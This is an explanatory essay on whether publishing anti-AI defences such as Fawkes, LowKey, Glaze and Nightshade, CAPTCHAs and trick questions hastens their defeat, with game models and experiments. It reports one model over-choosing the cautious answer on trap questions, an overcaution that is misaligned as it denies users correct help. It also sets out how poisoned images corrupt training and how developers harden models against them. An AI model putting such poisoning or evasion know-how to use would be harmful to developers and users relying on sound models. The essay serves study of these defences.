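# Published defences against AI models as training targets

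## What a published defence is and how it can lose its force

In July 2020, researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a free program that makes tiny changes to people's photos so that a face recognition model trained on those photos will fail to recognise the people in them. People had downloaded it more than 500,000 times by April 2021, according to *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021), and anyone who trained face recognition models could download it too.

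The release may have given those trainers what they needed to defeat the program, or better models might have defeated it even if nobody had studied it. The same uncertainty applies to altered artwork, the CAPTCHA puzzles websites use to keep out bots, trick questions that spread on social media, and attacks that come out of public contests to break a chatbot. If publication ruins a defence, its makers should keep it quiet or hold part of it back, but if progress would ruin it anyway, secrecy gains them little and keeps the defence from the people they wanted to help. Publication may also only make a defence fail sooner than it otherwise would, in which case the makers need to know how much sooner.

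### Who counts as the attacker

A *defence against a model* is anything someone makes so that an AI model fails at a task that person does not want it to do, such as recognising a face or passing as human. The *protector* is the person who uses or publishes the defence, and the *developer* is whoever trains the model.

Many of these defences rely on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs built or altered so that a model gets them wrong but a person does not. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the term more narrowly in its glossary, as a modified input that causes an error "at deployment time", when the finished model is in use. *Cloaking* acts earlier, during training. It makes small changes to a photo or artwork to stop a model from learning a face or style from it. A cloaked photo in the training data teaches the model the wrong features, so the model then fails to recognise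 the person in an unaltered picture from a street camera. NIST calls this data poisoning, in which "an adversary controls part of the training data".

The adversary in that definition is the person posting holiday pictures. Security researchers name the parties by what they do to the model, not by whose interests are at stake. In *Fawkes*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) therefore call their own users the "attackers" and the companies tracking them the "targets". Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the company the "defender", and note that this is odd because the company is the one trying to breach the user's privacy. The same photo that protects its owner's face is corrupt data to the developer, and any competent engineer would try to make the model withstand it. Ordinary work on making models robust can therefore weaken a defence even if nobody set out to harm the people who rely on it.

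People publish some material to show where models go wrong, rather than to guard anything in particular. A *public challenge* is an open invitation to make a model fail, or to beat a test on which models fail. An *adversarial benchmark* is a fixed set of test items chosen because models failed on them. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert questions. Its makers tried every candidate question on leading models and removed any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) went further with SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that each hide an impossibility among distracting numbers, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. A strong model attempted each candidate request. The researchers kept the requests that it failed and that read naturally, and a second model rewrote those the first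 had solved to make the trap harder to spot.

Choosing items this way can make scores on the set rise a little without any progress, because a model that fails an item partly by bad luck will tend to do better on it the next time.

*Adversarial training* means training a model on inputs built to fool it, labelled with the right answers. In the strict version, the trainer keeps producing new attacks against the model as it changes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that training against a published tool is much easier, because the protector has already committed to one attack, so the developer only has to beat that one. *Targeted hardening* is training or patching against one known defence or attack. *General progress* is improvement that defeats a defence even though nobody trained against it.

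### Three routes to failure

A protector who wants ordinary people to use a cloak has to give them a program or a website. That gives the developer *black-box access*, the ability to use the tool and see its output without seeing its code. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe how a developer can use this access to train a model to resist the cloak. The developer runs a public collection of labelled faces through the tool, then trains the model on both versions, so that the clean and altered photos of a person lead to the same name. The developer needs none of the real protectors' pictures for this, and hopes the resistance carries over to faces outside the collection. The developer can also use the same material to train a detector that picks out cloaked photos, and then discard those photos.

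Developers of language models do something similar when a user reports a jailbreak, text that gets a model past its safeguards. They often add filters or fine-tune the model (train it a little further) against that specific attack, according to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*.

A developer can also train on a defence by accident, because models learn from text and pictures collected from the web, where defences are published. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews how test items get into training data, whether directly, as paraphrases that a search for matching text misses, or through other datasets derived from the test. Photos can leak in a similar way. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that some people will have both cloaked and uncloaked pictures online, because they forgot to cloak a few or a friend posted an uncloaked one.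 A model that trains on both under one name learns the same thing as it would from deliberate hardening.

Developers who want accurate test scores try to keep test items out of their training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked all 1,535 of its training tasks against 3,251 items from twelve groups of benchmarks for exact matches, near-duplicates and overlap in meaning. But this kind of check covers only the tests that developers choose to include, and they are unlikely to include a trick question from social media.

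The developer can also just wait. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues use the term "oblivious" for a developer who knows nothing about the defence, adopts a better face recognition model when it appears, and applies it to photos collected years before. Waiting can work because nobody can improve the cloak on a photo that a company has already copied. Ben Zhao, one of the makers of Fawkes, was more hopeful. In a UChicago CS news item, Zhao expected "short term countermeasures" but thought such tools would keep a significant role in the long run. That prediction also depends on general progress in face recognition, so it could easily be wrong even if Zhao is right about the countermeasures.

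Knowing how published material reached a model is not enough to determine what the model can do with it. If five hundred puzzles slip into the training data, the model might learn only their answers, or it might learn the trick behind all of them.

### One question, one trick, one kind of mistake

In February 2026 a question spread on social media: the car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive? All four chat assistants in the original post said to walk, although the car has to be there to be washed. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

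A later model that answers "drive" may have learned only the answer to this one question, which would fix a single instance. It may have learned the trick of combining a short distance with a thing that has to come along. That would fix the method, and the model will also correctly answer the question about a flat tyre and a tyre shop 80 metres away. Or it may have become better at noticing unstated conditions of every sort, which would fix the whole class of weakness.

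These can differ by a wide margin, so a screenshot of a new model answering "drive" is evidence about only one question. Across 14 models, Li and colleagues measured 61.5% accuracy on questions of the car-wash type, compared with 82% to 93% on other families of hidden condition. Wu and colleagues' set covers a still broader range of impossible requests, and they filtered it for difficulty. In July 2026, the best of twelve models on that set avoided the trap 54.8% of the time.

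### Telling the outcomes apart

An example with invented numbers shows what better evidence would look like. Suppose a puzzle format defeats a model 90% of the time, and the format's makers publish 500 items with the answers. A year later the model's developer releases a new model, and someone measures how often it fails on the published items, on fresh items in the same format, and on items in a different, unpublished format that also defeated the old model 90% of the time.

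| Invented failure rates | Published items | Fresh items, same format | Different format, equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| New model, if it memorised | 10% | 80% | 85% |
| New model, if the developer hardened it | 10% | 15% | 70% |
| New model, if it is simply better | 12% | 12% | 12% |

Anyone who tests only the published items sees a fall from 90% to 10% or 12% for all three models and cannot tell them apart. The other two columns let a tester split the fall into three parts. The drop on the different format (90% minus the new rate there) roughly measures general progress. The gap between the different format and the fresh items is what the model gained on this specific format, and the gap between the fresh and published items is what it gained from having seen the published ones. For the model that memorised, the 80-point fall divides into 5 points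 of general progress, 5 for the format and 70 for the items. For the hardened model, the split is 20, 55 and 5. For the model that is simply better, all 78 points are general progress.

Only the large gaps in the table are easy to detect. With 500 items in each set, the standard error on the 5-point difference between 10% and 15% is about 2 points. With only 100 fresh items, it is nearly 4, and the difference could well be noise.

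Real models will be mixtures. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes benchmark scores as a blend of memorised questions, generalisation from similar training material and reliance on surface patterns, and recommends withheld items with varied wording. Behaviour close to the memorising row does occur, though. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), researchers put language models through classic psychology experiments. One Llama model showed a conformity effect of 46%, which looked like a replication of the human result, but the effect fell to 4% when the researchers replaced the surface content.

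The fresh items have to differ from the published ones by more than light rewording. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact recall that typically survives only small changes of wording, so a model that has memorised an item may still answer a lightly reworded version. The fresh items also need to have passed the same filter as the published ones. If the makers published only items the old model failed, but didn't filter the new batch that way, the new batch will be easier from the start and memorisation will be harder to detect.

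Even in a careful version of this test, a developer might train on fifty trick formats, including the supposedly unpublished one, and the result would look exactly like general progress. In the hardened row, the 20-point drop on the different format could be progress, or it could be skill that spilled over from the hardening. A model could also get every trap right by habitually choosing the cautious answer, which none of the table's three columns would show. Li and colleagues tested for this by pairing each question with a near-copy in which the hidden condition no longer applied. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk there. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the condition held, but it also chose the cautious answer in 18% of trials where the condition was absent, and it dropped from first place to fourth among ten models once both halves counted.

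Finding that a developer hardened a model against a published puzzle does not show that the puzzle would have lasted if it had stayed unpublished, since next year's model might have solved it without that hardening. The different format is therefore worth building as a stand-in for a defence that stayed private. In the hardened row, it still works 70% of the time, while the published format has fallen to 15%.

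Few people can fill in the whole table. Researchers running a controlled experiment come closest, because they can train one copy of a model on a tool's output and another without it, and so separate hardening from progress. But the experiment can't show them whether any company has trained on the tool's output. Records of deployed services can show roughly when a defence stopped working on a real product, but seldom why. Rando and colleagues complain that companies update closed models silently, which leaves outsiders unsure even of which version they tested. People who cloak their photos know even less, since they usually have no access to the model they hope to fool. Early in 2026, nearly four years after the last update to Fawkes, BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* called the app's effect on newer tools unclear.

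Public contests produce attack success rates, the share of attempts that work, for successive models. If last year's published attacks now fail while newly invented ones succeed as often as before, general progress is a poor explanation. The organisers can tell whether the model memorised the old attacks or learned to resist the method only if they held back some attacks of the same kind. Public question sets are good for catching memorisation when their makers have a *held-out set*, items kept from developers so that no model can have trained on them. Rando and colleagues doubt that a separate test set still exists for models whose training data may span nearly the whole internet. A held-out set also cannot separate hardening from general progress without an unpublished format of matched difficulty. Theorists can sometimes show, from the order in which the two sides move, that a fixed defence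 must eventually fail, but not which route will make it fail first.

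## Theory: which side moves last

Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, who invented the CAPTCHA, had a theory of what should happen when one fails. Their 2003 paper, *CAPTCHA*, defined it as a program that generates and grades tests that most people can pass but current computer programs can't. Yahoo! already used one of their designs, which required users to read a distorted word, to stop bots from signing up for thousands of free email accounts.

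Their definition requires the program's code to be public. An opponent may know everything about how the test works except the random choices the program makes each time, such as which word to show and how to bend the letters. They give the example of a test built on a large secret book. The user would see a paragraph from either the book or the best available text generator, and must judge whether it makes sense. This might tell people from machines quite well, but they don't count it as a CAPTCHA because anyone who got hold of the book could beat it without any advance in AI.

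The rule lets von Ahn and colleagues borrow a method from cryptography. Cryptographers argue that a cipher is safe by showing that anyone who could break it could also solve a problem that experts agree is hard, such as factoring very large numbers. Von Ahn and colleagues link passing their test to solving a hard AI problem in the same way. A test V is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people pass it with probability above β, and if anyone with a program that passes with probability above η could use it to solve a hard AI problem. "Hard" means only that no current program solves the problem and that AI researchers agree a solution is hard to find. They say no stronger guarantee is possible because, on a mechanistic view, the human brain is already a program that passes the test.

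They draw a "win-win" argument from this. Either nobody breaks the test and websites can tell people from bots, or somebody breaks it and so solves a useful AI problem. They expected publication to help with the second outcome because, they write, researchers have eventually solved most AI problems that were stated precisely and publicised, such as chess.

That remark describes the effect a protector fears, though they counted it as a benefit. It is weak evidence that publicising a problem causes it to be solved, because they give only one example and don't compare it with equally hard problems that nobody publicised. Researchers may well also prefer to state precisely the problems they already hope to solve.

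### Who wins when a CAPTCHA breaks

When someone breaks a test, AI research benefits only if that person shares the method, and a spammer has good reason to keep it secret. The website's owner loses a working test either way.

Von Ahn and colleagues say the owner can recover by switching to a different AI problem or by repeating the test. A program that passes 10% of the time passes twice in a row only 1% of the time, while a person who passes 90% of the time does so 81% of the time. But in their general bound, the number of repetitions grows with 1/(β − η)², where β − η is the gap between people's and programs' pass rates. If programs improve from 10% to 80% while people stay at 90%, the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1 and the bound grows 64-fold. Few people would take that many tests to get an email account, and repetition doesn't help at all once programs match people.

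Breaking a test does not always solve a useful problem either. The proofs tie each test to one particular collection of images and one particular set of distortions, so a successful solver provably handles those and nothing else. Even there, the guarantee can be thin. In one design, called MATCHA, the user sees two images and decides whether one is a distorted copy of the other. Von Ahn and colleagues prove that a solver with success rate η yields a program that can pick out the original of a distorted image, from a collection of n, with probability at least

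η / (1 + 2n(1 − η)).

With 1,000 images and a solver that passes 90% of the time, the formula guarantees a success rate of 0.45%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The solver would have to pass 99.9% of the time before the formula guaranteed even one success in three. A real solver might do far better than this minimum, but a bot that passes 90% of the time already makes the test useless to the website, whether or not it advances AI.

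The early breaks gave mixed evidence on this point. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik wrote a program that passed Yahoo!'s test about 80% of the time, and they claimed significant progress in reading text generally. Von Ahn and colleagues welcomed it but noted there was no proof that the program could read words distorted in other ways. Commercial solvers look more like targeted hardening. In *CAPTCHAs*, a set of lecture slides on internet crime, Levchenko (2018) describes them as fragile and tuned to one family of tests. After news broke in December 2009 of a solver for reCAPTCHA, a widely used test, a redesign made the solver useless in nine days.

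Attackers could also hire people to solve the tests instead of solving the AI problem, at about a tenth of a cent per test by Levchenko's figures. The win-win argument leaves out this outcome, in which the test fails to keep out automated abuse and nobody learns anything about AI.

The website has one lasting advantage because users must answer a CAPTCHA within a short time. A solver written next year can't pass the tests that bots failed this year. Von Ahn and colleagues contrast this with encryption, where a message may have to stay secret for years, so the cipher must resist programs that don't exist yet. A cloaked photo is much more like an encrypted message, since it must also resist future programs.

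### Photos that stay in the collection

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues make the order of moves explicit by writing cloaking as a game. The simplest version, the static game, has a single exchange:

1. The protector takes photos X, labelled with the correct names Y, from a distribution 𝔻 of such pictures.
2. The protector applies a cloak, X_adv = Attack(X), and posts the result. The names stay correct.
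3. The developer collects (X_adv, Y) and trains a model, f = train(X_adv, Y).
4. The model receives a new, unaltered photo x of a person y. The protector wins if f(x) ≠ y and if the cloaked photos still look like the originals, which the game expresses as O(X, X_adv) = 1.

A cloak that succeeds in this game can still be a poor choice, because the game gives the developer only one attempt. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore define a dynamic game with rounds i = 1, 2, 3, .... In each round, the protector posts new photos cloaked with the current method, Attack_i. The developer adds them to the photos from earlier rounds and trains on any part of the collection, using the current training method, train_i. Both sides can change their methods between rounds, but the protector can't change a photo that the developer already holds.

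Suppose in round 5 the developer finds a training method that resists the cloaks of rounds 1 and 2. The developer can then train on the photos from those two rounds and ignore everything newer, however good the later cloaks were. This works because the person's face has barely changed, and a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this a *retroactive defence* (in their terms the developer is the defender).

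The protector stays safe through round n only if Attack_j defeats train_i for every pair of rounds with j ≤ i ≤ n. Over ten rounds that makes 55 pairs, and the developer succeeds if the attack fails in any one of them. An oblivious developer, who only waits for better models, can also succeed by applying each new model to photos collected before its release, since nobody could have had access to that model when designing cloaks for those photos.

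This is why Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say there is no arms race, in which each side can answer the other's latest move. A better cloak protects only photos that nobody has collected yet, while a better model works on all the old ones. They do describe one short exchange that resembles an arms race. A developer might run an accurate but vulnerable model first, and fall back on a more robust one whenever the first has low confidence in its match. Users could respond by colluding, so that the first model confidently but wrongly matches one person's face to another's cloaked photos. The developer could then add a detector for cloaked photos and send those matches to the robust model as well. Users would then need cloaks that also fool the detector, and they would have to post them before knowing how it works.

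Even a perfect cloak would not protect most people, because a developer can limit its collection to pictures posted before the first cloaking tools came out.

Some of the people who built Fawkes reached a similar view of its prospects. In *SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology*, Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) found that no existing tool is robust over the long term. They point out that a developer can keep trying to break a photo's protection for years, and that modern systems need only one clean reference picture to identify someone. They cite a case in which Clearview AI identified a person from a faint reflection in a mirror.

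*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to paintings and drawings. An artist can upload a better-protected version of a picture, but the older version may survive in an internet archive. The University of Chicago team behind Glaze, a program that cloaks artwork to stop image generators from copying its style, rejected the paper's conclusion. They replied that "Security is an ongoing battle" and that virus scanners and spam filters are useful even though they can't guarantee protection against future attacks. Artists can update the program and treat their images again.

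Hönig and colleagues are clearly right about someone who already has the old files. A spam filter is a poor comparison there because it only has to deal with new mail. But many people who imitate an artist will download whatever is currently online, and re-treated images can still stop them. An artist also keeps producing new work, perhaps in a changing style, whereas a face stays much the same for decades. The case against an arms race is therefore strongest for faces and large, permanent collections.

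It also depends on the developer being free to keep the photos. If a law forced companies to delete what they had scraped, the protector could start over with the companies that obeyed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people should look to legislation for protection.

### When the protector moves last

The order reverses if the protector alters the input at the moment of use. Someone who walks past a camera in specially patterned glasses or make-up is trying to fool a model that the developer has already trained and installed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that such evasion favours the protector, who can study how the developer hardened the model and design a new pattern to get around it. Security researchers call this an *adaptive attack*. A website with a CAPTCHA is in the same position when it introduces a new test that existing solvers have not been trained on.

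This distinction helps resolve an apparent contradiction in the literature. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys protective uses of adversarial examples and describes the underlying weakness as durable, since more than a decade of new model designs has not removed it. It also warns that a protector who commits to an alteration at release cannot improve it afterwards, and that claims of protection most often fail against informed opponents. These points are compatible because, if every new model has some weakness, a protector who moves last can find it. A protected photo posted in 2020 targets the weaknesses models had in 2020, and the developer only has to fix those.

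Moving last is less of an advantage in practice than in the game. A person in patterned glasses usually can't see the model's output, so they don't know whether the pattern worked or when to change it. If a shop sells one pattern to thousands of customers, the developer can buy a pair and train against it, so those customers have in effect moved first. Wenger, Shan and colleagues add that evasion protects only once, because the system may add the camera image to its reference collection. The person is then in the same position as someone who has posted a cloaked photo.

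### What publication costs over time

The dynamic game implies that a fixed cloak will fail if models keep improving, but it does not predict when. Invented numbers can show where publication makes a difference. Suppose a new generation of models appears every year, and each has an independent 30% chance of defeating a given cloak that nobody has trained against. The cloak then survives t years with probability 0.7^t. If publication lets developers train against the cloak and raises the yearly chance to 50%, that probability falls to 0.5^t.

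| Years the protection must last | Survives, 30% yearly risk | Survives, 50% yearly risk | Cost of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 20.0 points |
| 2 | 49.0% | 25.0% | 24.0 points |
| 3 | 34.3% | 12.5% | 21.8 points |
| 5 | 16.8% | 3.1% | 13.7 points |
| 10 | 2.8% | 0.1% | 2.7 points |

A defence will almost certainly fail within ten years, whether or not it is published. Secrecy makes it about 29 times as likely to survive that long, but the chance is still only 2.8%. Publication matters most to someone who needs protection for only a year or two, because it lowers the chance of survival by 20 to 24 percentage points. That group could include artists waiting for a court ruling. The Glaze team similarly says that its tool is "not a permanent solution" but may protect artists while slower legal and regulatory efforts take hold.

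When an owner can replace a defence, the risk of losing it recurs every year. If a website introduced a new CAPTCHA each January, the test would last the whole year in seven years out of ten, on average, at the lower risk, and in five out of ten at the higher risk.

The assumption of independent yearly chances is probably the weakest part of this argument. Cloaks differ, and one that has survived five generations of models is likely to be tougher than average. If half of all cloaks face a 10% yearly risk and the other half 50%, the average risk in the first year is still 30%, but 17.5% of cloaks last ten years, compared with 2.8% if all face a 30% risk every year. In that case, secrecy could be worth something over long periods too. Accelerating progress in AI would have the opposite effect. Publication might also do most of its damage in the first year, when developers train against the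 new tool, and add little after that.

### A key instead of a secret design

Security engineers have distrusted secret designs since the nineteenth century, although the table makes secrecy look attractive for short-lived defences. *La cryptographie militaire* (Kerckhoffs, 1883) lists six requirements for an army's cipher. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, that security should depend only on the choice of key and everything else should be considered public knowledge.

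Kerckhoffs reasoned that if a system of code books and devices has to stay secret, an army can trust it only to a few commanders, because any officer who carries it into battle may lose it. Cloaking tools have the same problem on a larger scale because anyone can download them.

Kerckhoffs also had to answer people who argued that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. He replied that some messages matter for longer, such as a besieged commander's report to the army coming to relieve him. And once the enemy has worked out one message, they can instantly read every later one in the same key. A published cloak has a similar weakness, because a developer who learns to resist it on one group of faces may be able to resist it on everyone's.

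Defenders can still keep some details private. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) distinguishes obscurity as the main protection, which Kerckhoffs warned against, from obscurity as one measure among many. The Glaze team keeps its source code closed to make adaptive attacks harder, but admits that a future algorithm could overcome the tool. Keeping the code closed may delay attacks, but developers still have black-box access.

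A secret key would be better than a closed program, if anyone could build a cloak that used one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two conditions for a legitimate secret in machine learning. Its owner must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an opponent who queries the system must not be able to extract it. These conditions were written with people who run models in mind, and for them a secret key can work. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposes protecting a classifier with a public algorithm and a secret key, which the classifier's owner can change at any time. A cloak fails the first condition because a new key would protect only new photos, not those already scraped. It may also fail the second if a friend posts the unaltered picture,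 since anyone with both versions can subtract one from the other to see exactly what the cloak did.

In a footnote, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider giving each user u a private random key k_u, so that the program computes X_adv = Attack(X, k_u). A developer could still download the program and train a model on its output under thousands of other keys, but the hope is that what the model learned would not carry over to k_u. They say that existing cloaks don't achieve this and that designing one that does is an open problem.

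Varying the pattern from image to image isn't enough, because a developer can generate as many patterns as they want and train on what they have in common. Fawkes already computes a different pattern for every photo, as Shan and colleagues explain, because the pattern depends on the photo and on a picture of another person that it is meant to resemble. The Glaze team likewise says that its changes differ from one artwork to the next. These patterns probably must have something in common, since a cloak has to fool models that its maker has never seen, which suggests that it exploits weaknesses many models share. A keyed cloak, however, would need each user's pattern to be so distinct that resistance to one gave no help with the next. I know of no proof that a cloak can't meet both requirements.

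Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that even if a design succeeded, a developer could still wait for a better model. In the invented example, a perfect key would at best lower the yearly risk from 50% back to 30%, leaving the cloak only a 2.8% chance of lasting ten years.

Some researchers are therefore trying to limit what any model can learn from a protected picture, whether or not its trainer knows the method. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes earlier work that derives certified upper bounds on the accuracy a model can reach after training on protected data. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) has a similar aim and tests its method against adversarial training, because nobody can amend the data after release. The resulting model reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% lower than with the original images. That is a real loss for the developer,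 but the test covers only one known countermeasure.

A cloaked photo has to remain recognisable to the owner's friends, so at least one kind of learner, the human brain, can always recognise the face in it. A guarantee of protection can therefore hold only for a specified set of training methods, and the developer can wait for a method outside that set.

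## Experiments on disguising faces, artwork and writing

### How Fawkes alters a photo

Fawkes has to change what a model learns from a photo without visibly changing the photo. Face recognition systems use a *feature extractor*, a neural network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures of the same person. A large system typically identifies a new picture by finding the stored picture with the most similar list and returning the name attached to it.

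Shan and colleagues start with a user's photo, x, and a photo x_T of someone with very different features. The program then searches for a small change δ that solves

minimise Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x ⊕ δ)), subject to |δ| < ρ.

Here Φ is a feature extractor, Dist is the distance between two lists of numbers, ⊕ applies the change to the photo, and ρ limits how visible the change may be. In one example, the program moves the numbers for photos of Gwyneth Paltrow towards those for Patrick Dempsey, although a person still sees Paltrow. It aims for another real face because pushing the numbers as far as possible from the true ones would produce extreme values that a developer could easily spot.

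Suppose the extractor produced only two numbers per picture. Alice's real face gives values near (0, 0), her cloaked photos give (9, 1), and a stranger's photos give (3, 2). A street camera then takes a picture of Alice that gives (0.5, 0). That point is 3.2 units from the stranger's photos and 8.6 from Alice's stored cloaked photos, so the system returns the stranger's name.

Users don't know which feature extractor a developer will use, so Fawkes computes its changes to a photo using its own extractor and relies on those changes also working on others. Shan and colleagues reported more than 95% protection however the developer trained the model, and 100% in tests on face recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. They warned that a developer with many uncloaked photos of someone could undo the protection, and that few people control every picture of them that friends, employers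 and the media post.

### Clearview's claim and a test of it

Within weeks of the tool's release, Hoan Ton-That, chief executive of the face recognition company Clearview AI, tried cloaked photos on its app and said they did not interfere with it. He added that the company could use such images to get better at making sense of altered pictures. His comments appear in ABS-CBN's *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition*, a syndicated New York Times story by Kashmir Hill. Clearview already held billions of unaltered photos, so his trial is weak evidence about how well cloaking works for people who cloak all their photos.

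In the UChicago CS news item, Ben Zhao replied that Ton-That was describing something like adversarial training, which does not work against data poisoning. Zhao said that training on cloaked photos "will corrupt the model", because the model would have no information about which of a person's photos are cloaked. That is a fair point about photos scraped from the web, but a developer can also run Fawkes on face photos it already has, and then it knows which ones are cloaked.

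Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this in 2021 on FaceScrub, a public collection of more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, they treated one celebrity as the protector and cloaked all of that person's training pictures (70% of the total) at the tool's strongest setting. They left the other 529 people's pictures uncloaked. The model then had to name the protector in the remaining 30% of the protector's pictures, which were also uncloaked. The researchers repeated this with 20 different celebrities and averaged the error rates. They tested the original Fawkes (version 0.3), its April 2021 update (version 1.0), and LowKey, a similar tool that another research group had put online in January 2021.

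With an ordinary extractor called WebFace, the system failed to recognise cloaked users 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected users.

The researchers then hardened the extractor as a developer with black-box access would, using clean and cloaked photos of other FaceScrub celebrities: 265 people for the original Fawkes, 50 of them for the update and 150 for LowKey. The training took 500 steps of 32 pictures each, which is very little by the field's standards. Afterwards, the error rate for cloaked users was no higher than for the average user with any of the three cloaks.

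None of the test protectors was among the 265 people, so the extractor could not have memorised their faces. It had learned to recognise people despite the cloak. The result also held on PubFig, a collection of 150 celebrities that the researchers had kept out of the training. Ton-That was right that a developer could benefit from cloaked photos, at least if the developer made them. The Fawkes program came with the extractor the researchers had started from, so its release gave developers both a model to harden and the means to harden it.

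Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also trained a detector on clean and cloaked pictures of 25 people and tested it on pictures of 20 others. Its precision (the share of flagged pictures that were cloaked) and recall (the share of cloaked pictures that it flagged) were both 99.8%. Half of the test pictures were cloaked, a far higher share than on the web. If one photo in 1,000 were cloaked, the same detector would flag about 3,000 photos per million, and two-thirds of those would be false alarms. This would matter little to a developer who discards flagged photos, because it would lose only 0.2% of its clean ones. But the researchers also worry that police might target people who cloak their photos, and false alarms would matter more for that use.

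Keeping a tool private may not be enough if somebody else publishes a similar one. A detector trained only on Fawkes pictures recognised LowKey pictures with 99.4% accuracy, though one trained on LowKey caught only 43.9% of Fawkes pictures.

### Models that nobody trained against the cloaks

The same researchers tested the cloaks against several extractors that had not been trained on cloaked photos. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only on WebFace, the extractor it had targeted. Its protection didn't transfer to the others. Some of these were older than Fawkes, so neither its publication nor later progress in extractors explains its failure against them.

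This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect results of 2020, but part of the difference may come from how a system uses the features. Shan and colleagues tested systems that train a classifier on users' photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tried a version of this that trains only the final layer, and Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey caused errors at least 93% of the time. The rate was 73–77% when the system looked for the closest stored picture, a method that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider more typical of large systems.

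Fawkes 1.0 did better than the original. It caused a 100% error rate on its new target, an extractor called Celeb1M, and also worked against several older ones. But it failed against MagFace, which came out in March 2021, a month before the update.

The update also did little for people who had already used the old version. When half of a user's photos carried the old cloak and half the new one, Celeb1M's error rate was only 6%. A system that looks for the closest picture can identify someone from a single stored photo with roughly the right numbers, and the old cloak left plenty of those. In 2020 Shan had advised people with many photos online to post even more cloaked ones, so that these would outnumber the rest. That advice makes sense for a classifier that learns from all of someone's photos together, but it helps much less against closest-picture matching, where Radiya-Dixit and colleagues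 found that a single uncloaked photo could greatly reduce the protection.

LowKey is the clearest case in which publication alone did harm. It fooled all the conventional face extractors, including MagFace, which appeared two months later, but an extractor trained on LowKey's output defeated it immediately.

The one model that resisted LowKey without such training was based on CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI. Unmodified, CLIP recognised 83% of faces and made 29% errors on people who used LowKey. Ordinary fine-tuning on faces raised its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues recovered much of it by mixing the two models' weights:

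θ = 0.6 · θ_tuned + 0.4 · θ_CLIP.

The mixture recognised 92% of faces and had a 16% error rate on LowKey users. This is weaker evidence for simply waiting than it first appears, because a developer who knew nothing about cloaks would probably have chosen the version with over 95% accuracy, which LowKey could still fool. The researchers show that a developer can run the robust model alongside MagFace without losing accuracy, but only a developer who expects altered photos has much reason to do so.

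They also found evidence for general progress outside face recognition. They altered images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled everyday pictures, to fool four leading models of 2015. They then showed the same images to later models that nobody had trained against them.

| Model | Year | Correct on clean pictures | Correct on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 76% | 8% |
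| Dual Path Network-107 | 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ViT-16 | 2020 | 83% | 57% |

Accuracy rose far more on the altered pictures than on clean ones, though the gains were uneven, as the 2019 model shows. Five years of progress greatly weakened the fixed attack, but it still lowered even the best model's accuracy by 26 points.

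Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that they used curated collections with only one person cloaking at a time, which may have made the developer's job easier than in practice. Their pictures were also already cropped and aligned. However, they favoured the protector by counting only the system's first guess, while police might accept a list of 50 candidates. They argue that the developer's advantage doesn't depend on these details. That is plausible for the retraining result, which was very large, but the experiment can't show how often real companies retrain.

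### Glaze, Nightshade and LightShed

Glaze disguises artistic style in roughly the way Fawkes disguises faces. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) explains that Glaze first picks a style from artists whose work is in the public domain. The style should differ enough from the user's own to protect it, but not so much that the changes show. Glaze then makes a hidden version of the picture in that style and shifts the original's features towards it. An image generator that trains on the result learns to imitate the wrong style.

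Nightshade is designed to damage the generator. A Nightshade picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but its features resemble a cat's, so a generator that trains on it learns a distorted meaning of "dog". Because many concepts have few pictures in the training collections, a few dozen altered ones can be enough to do damage. The damage also spreads to related words such as "wolf" and "puppy".

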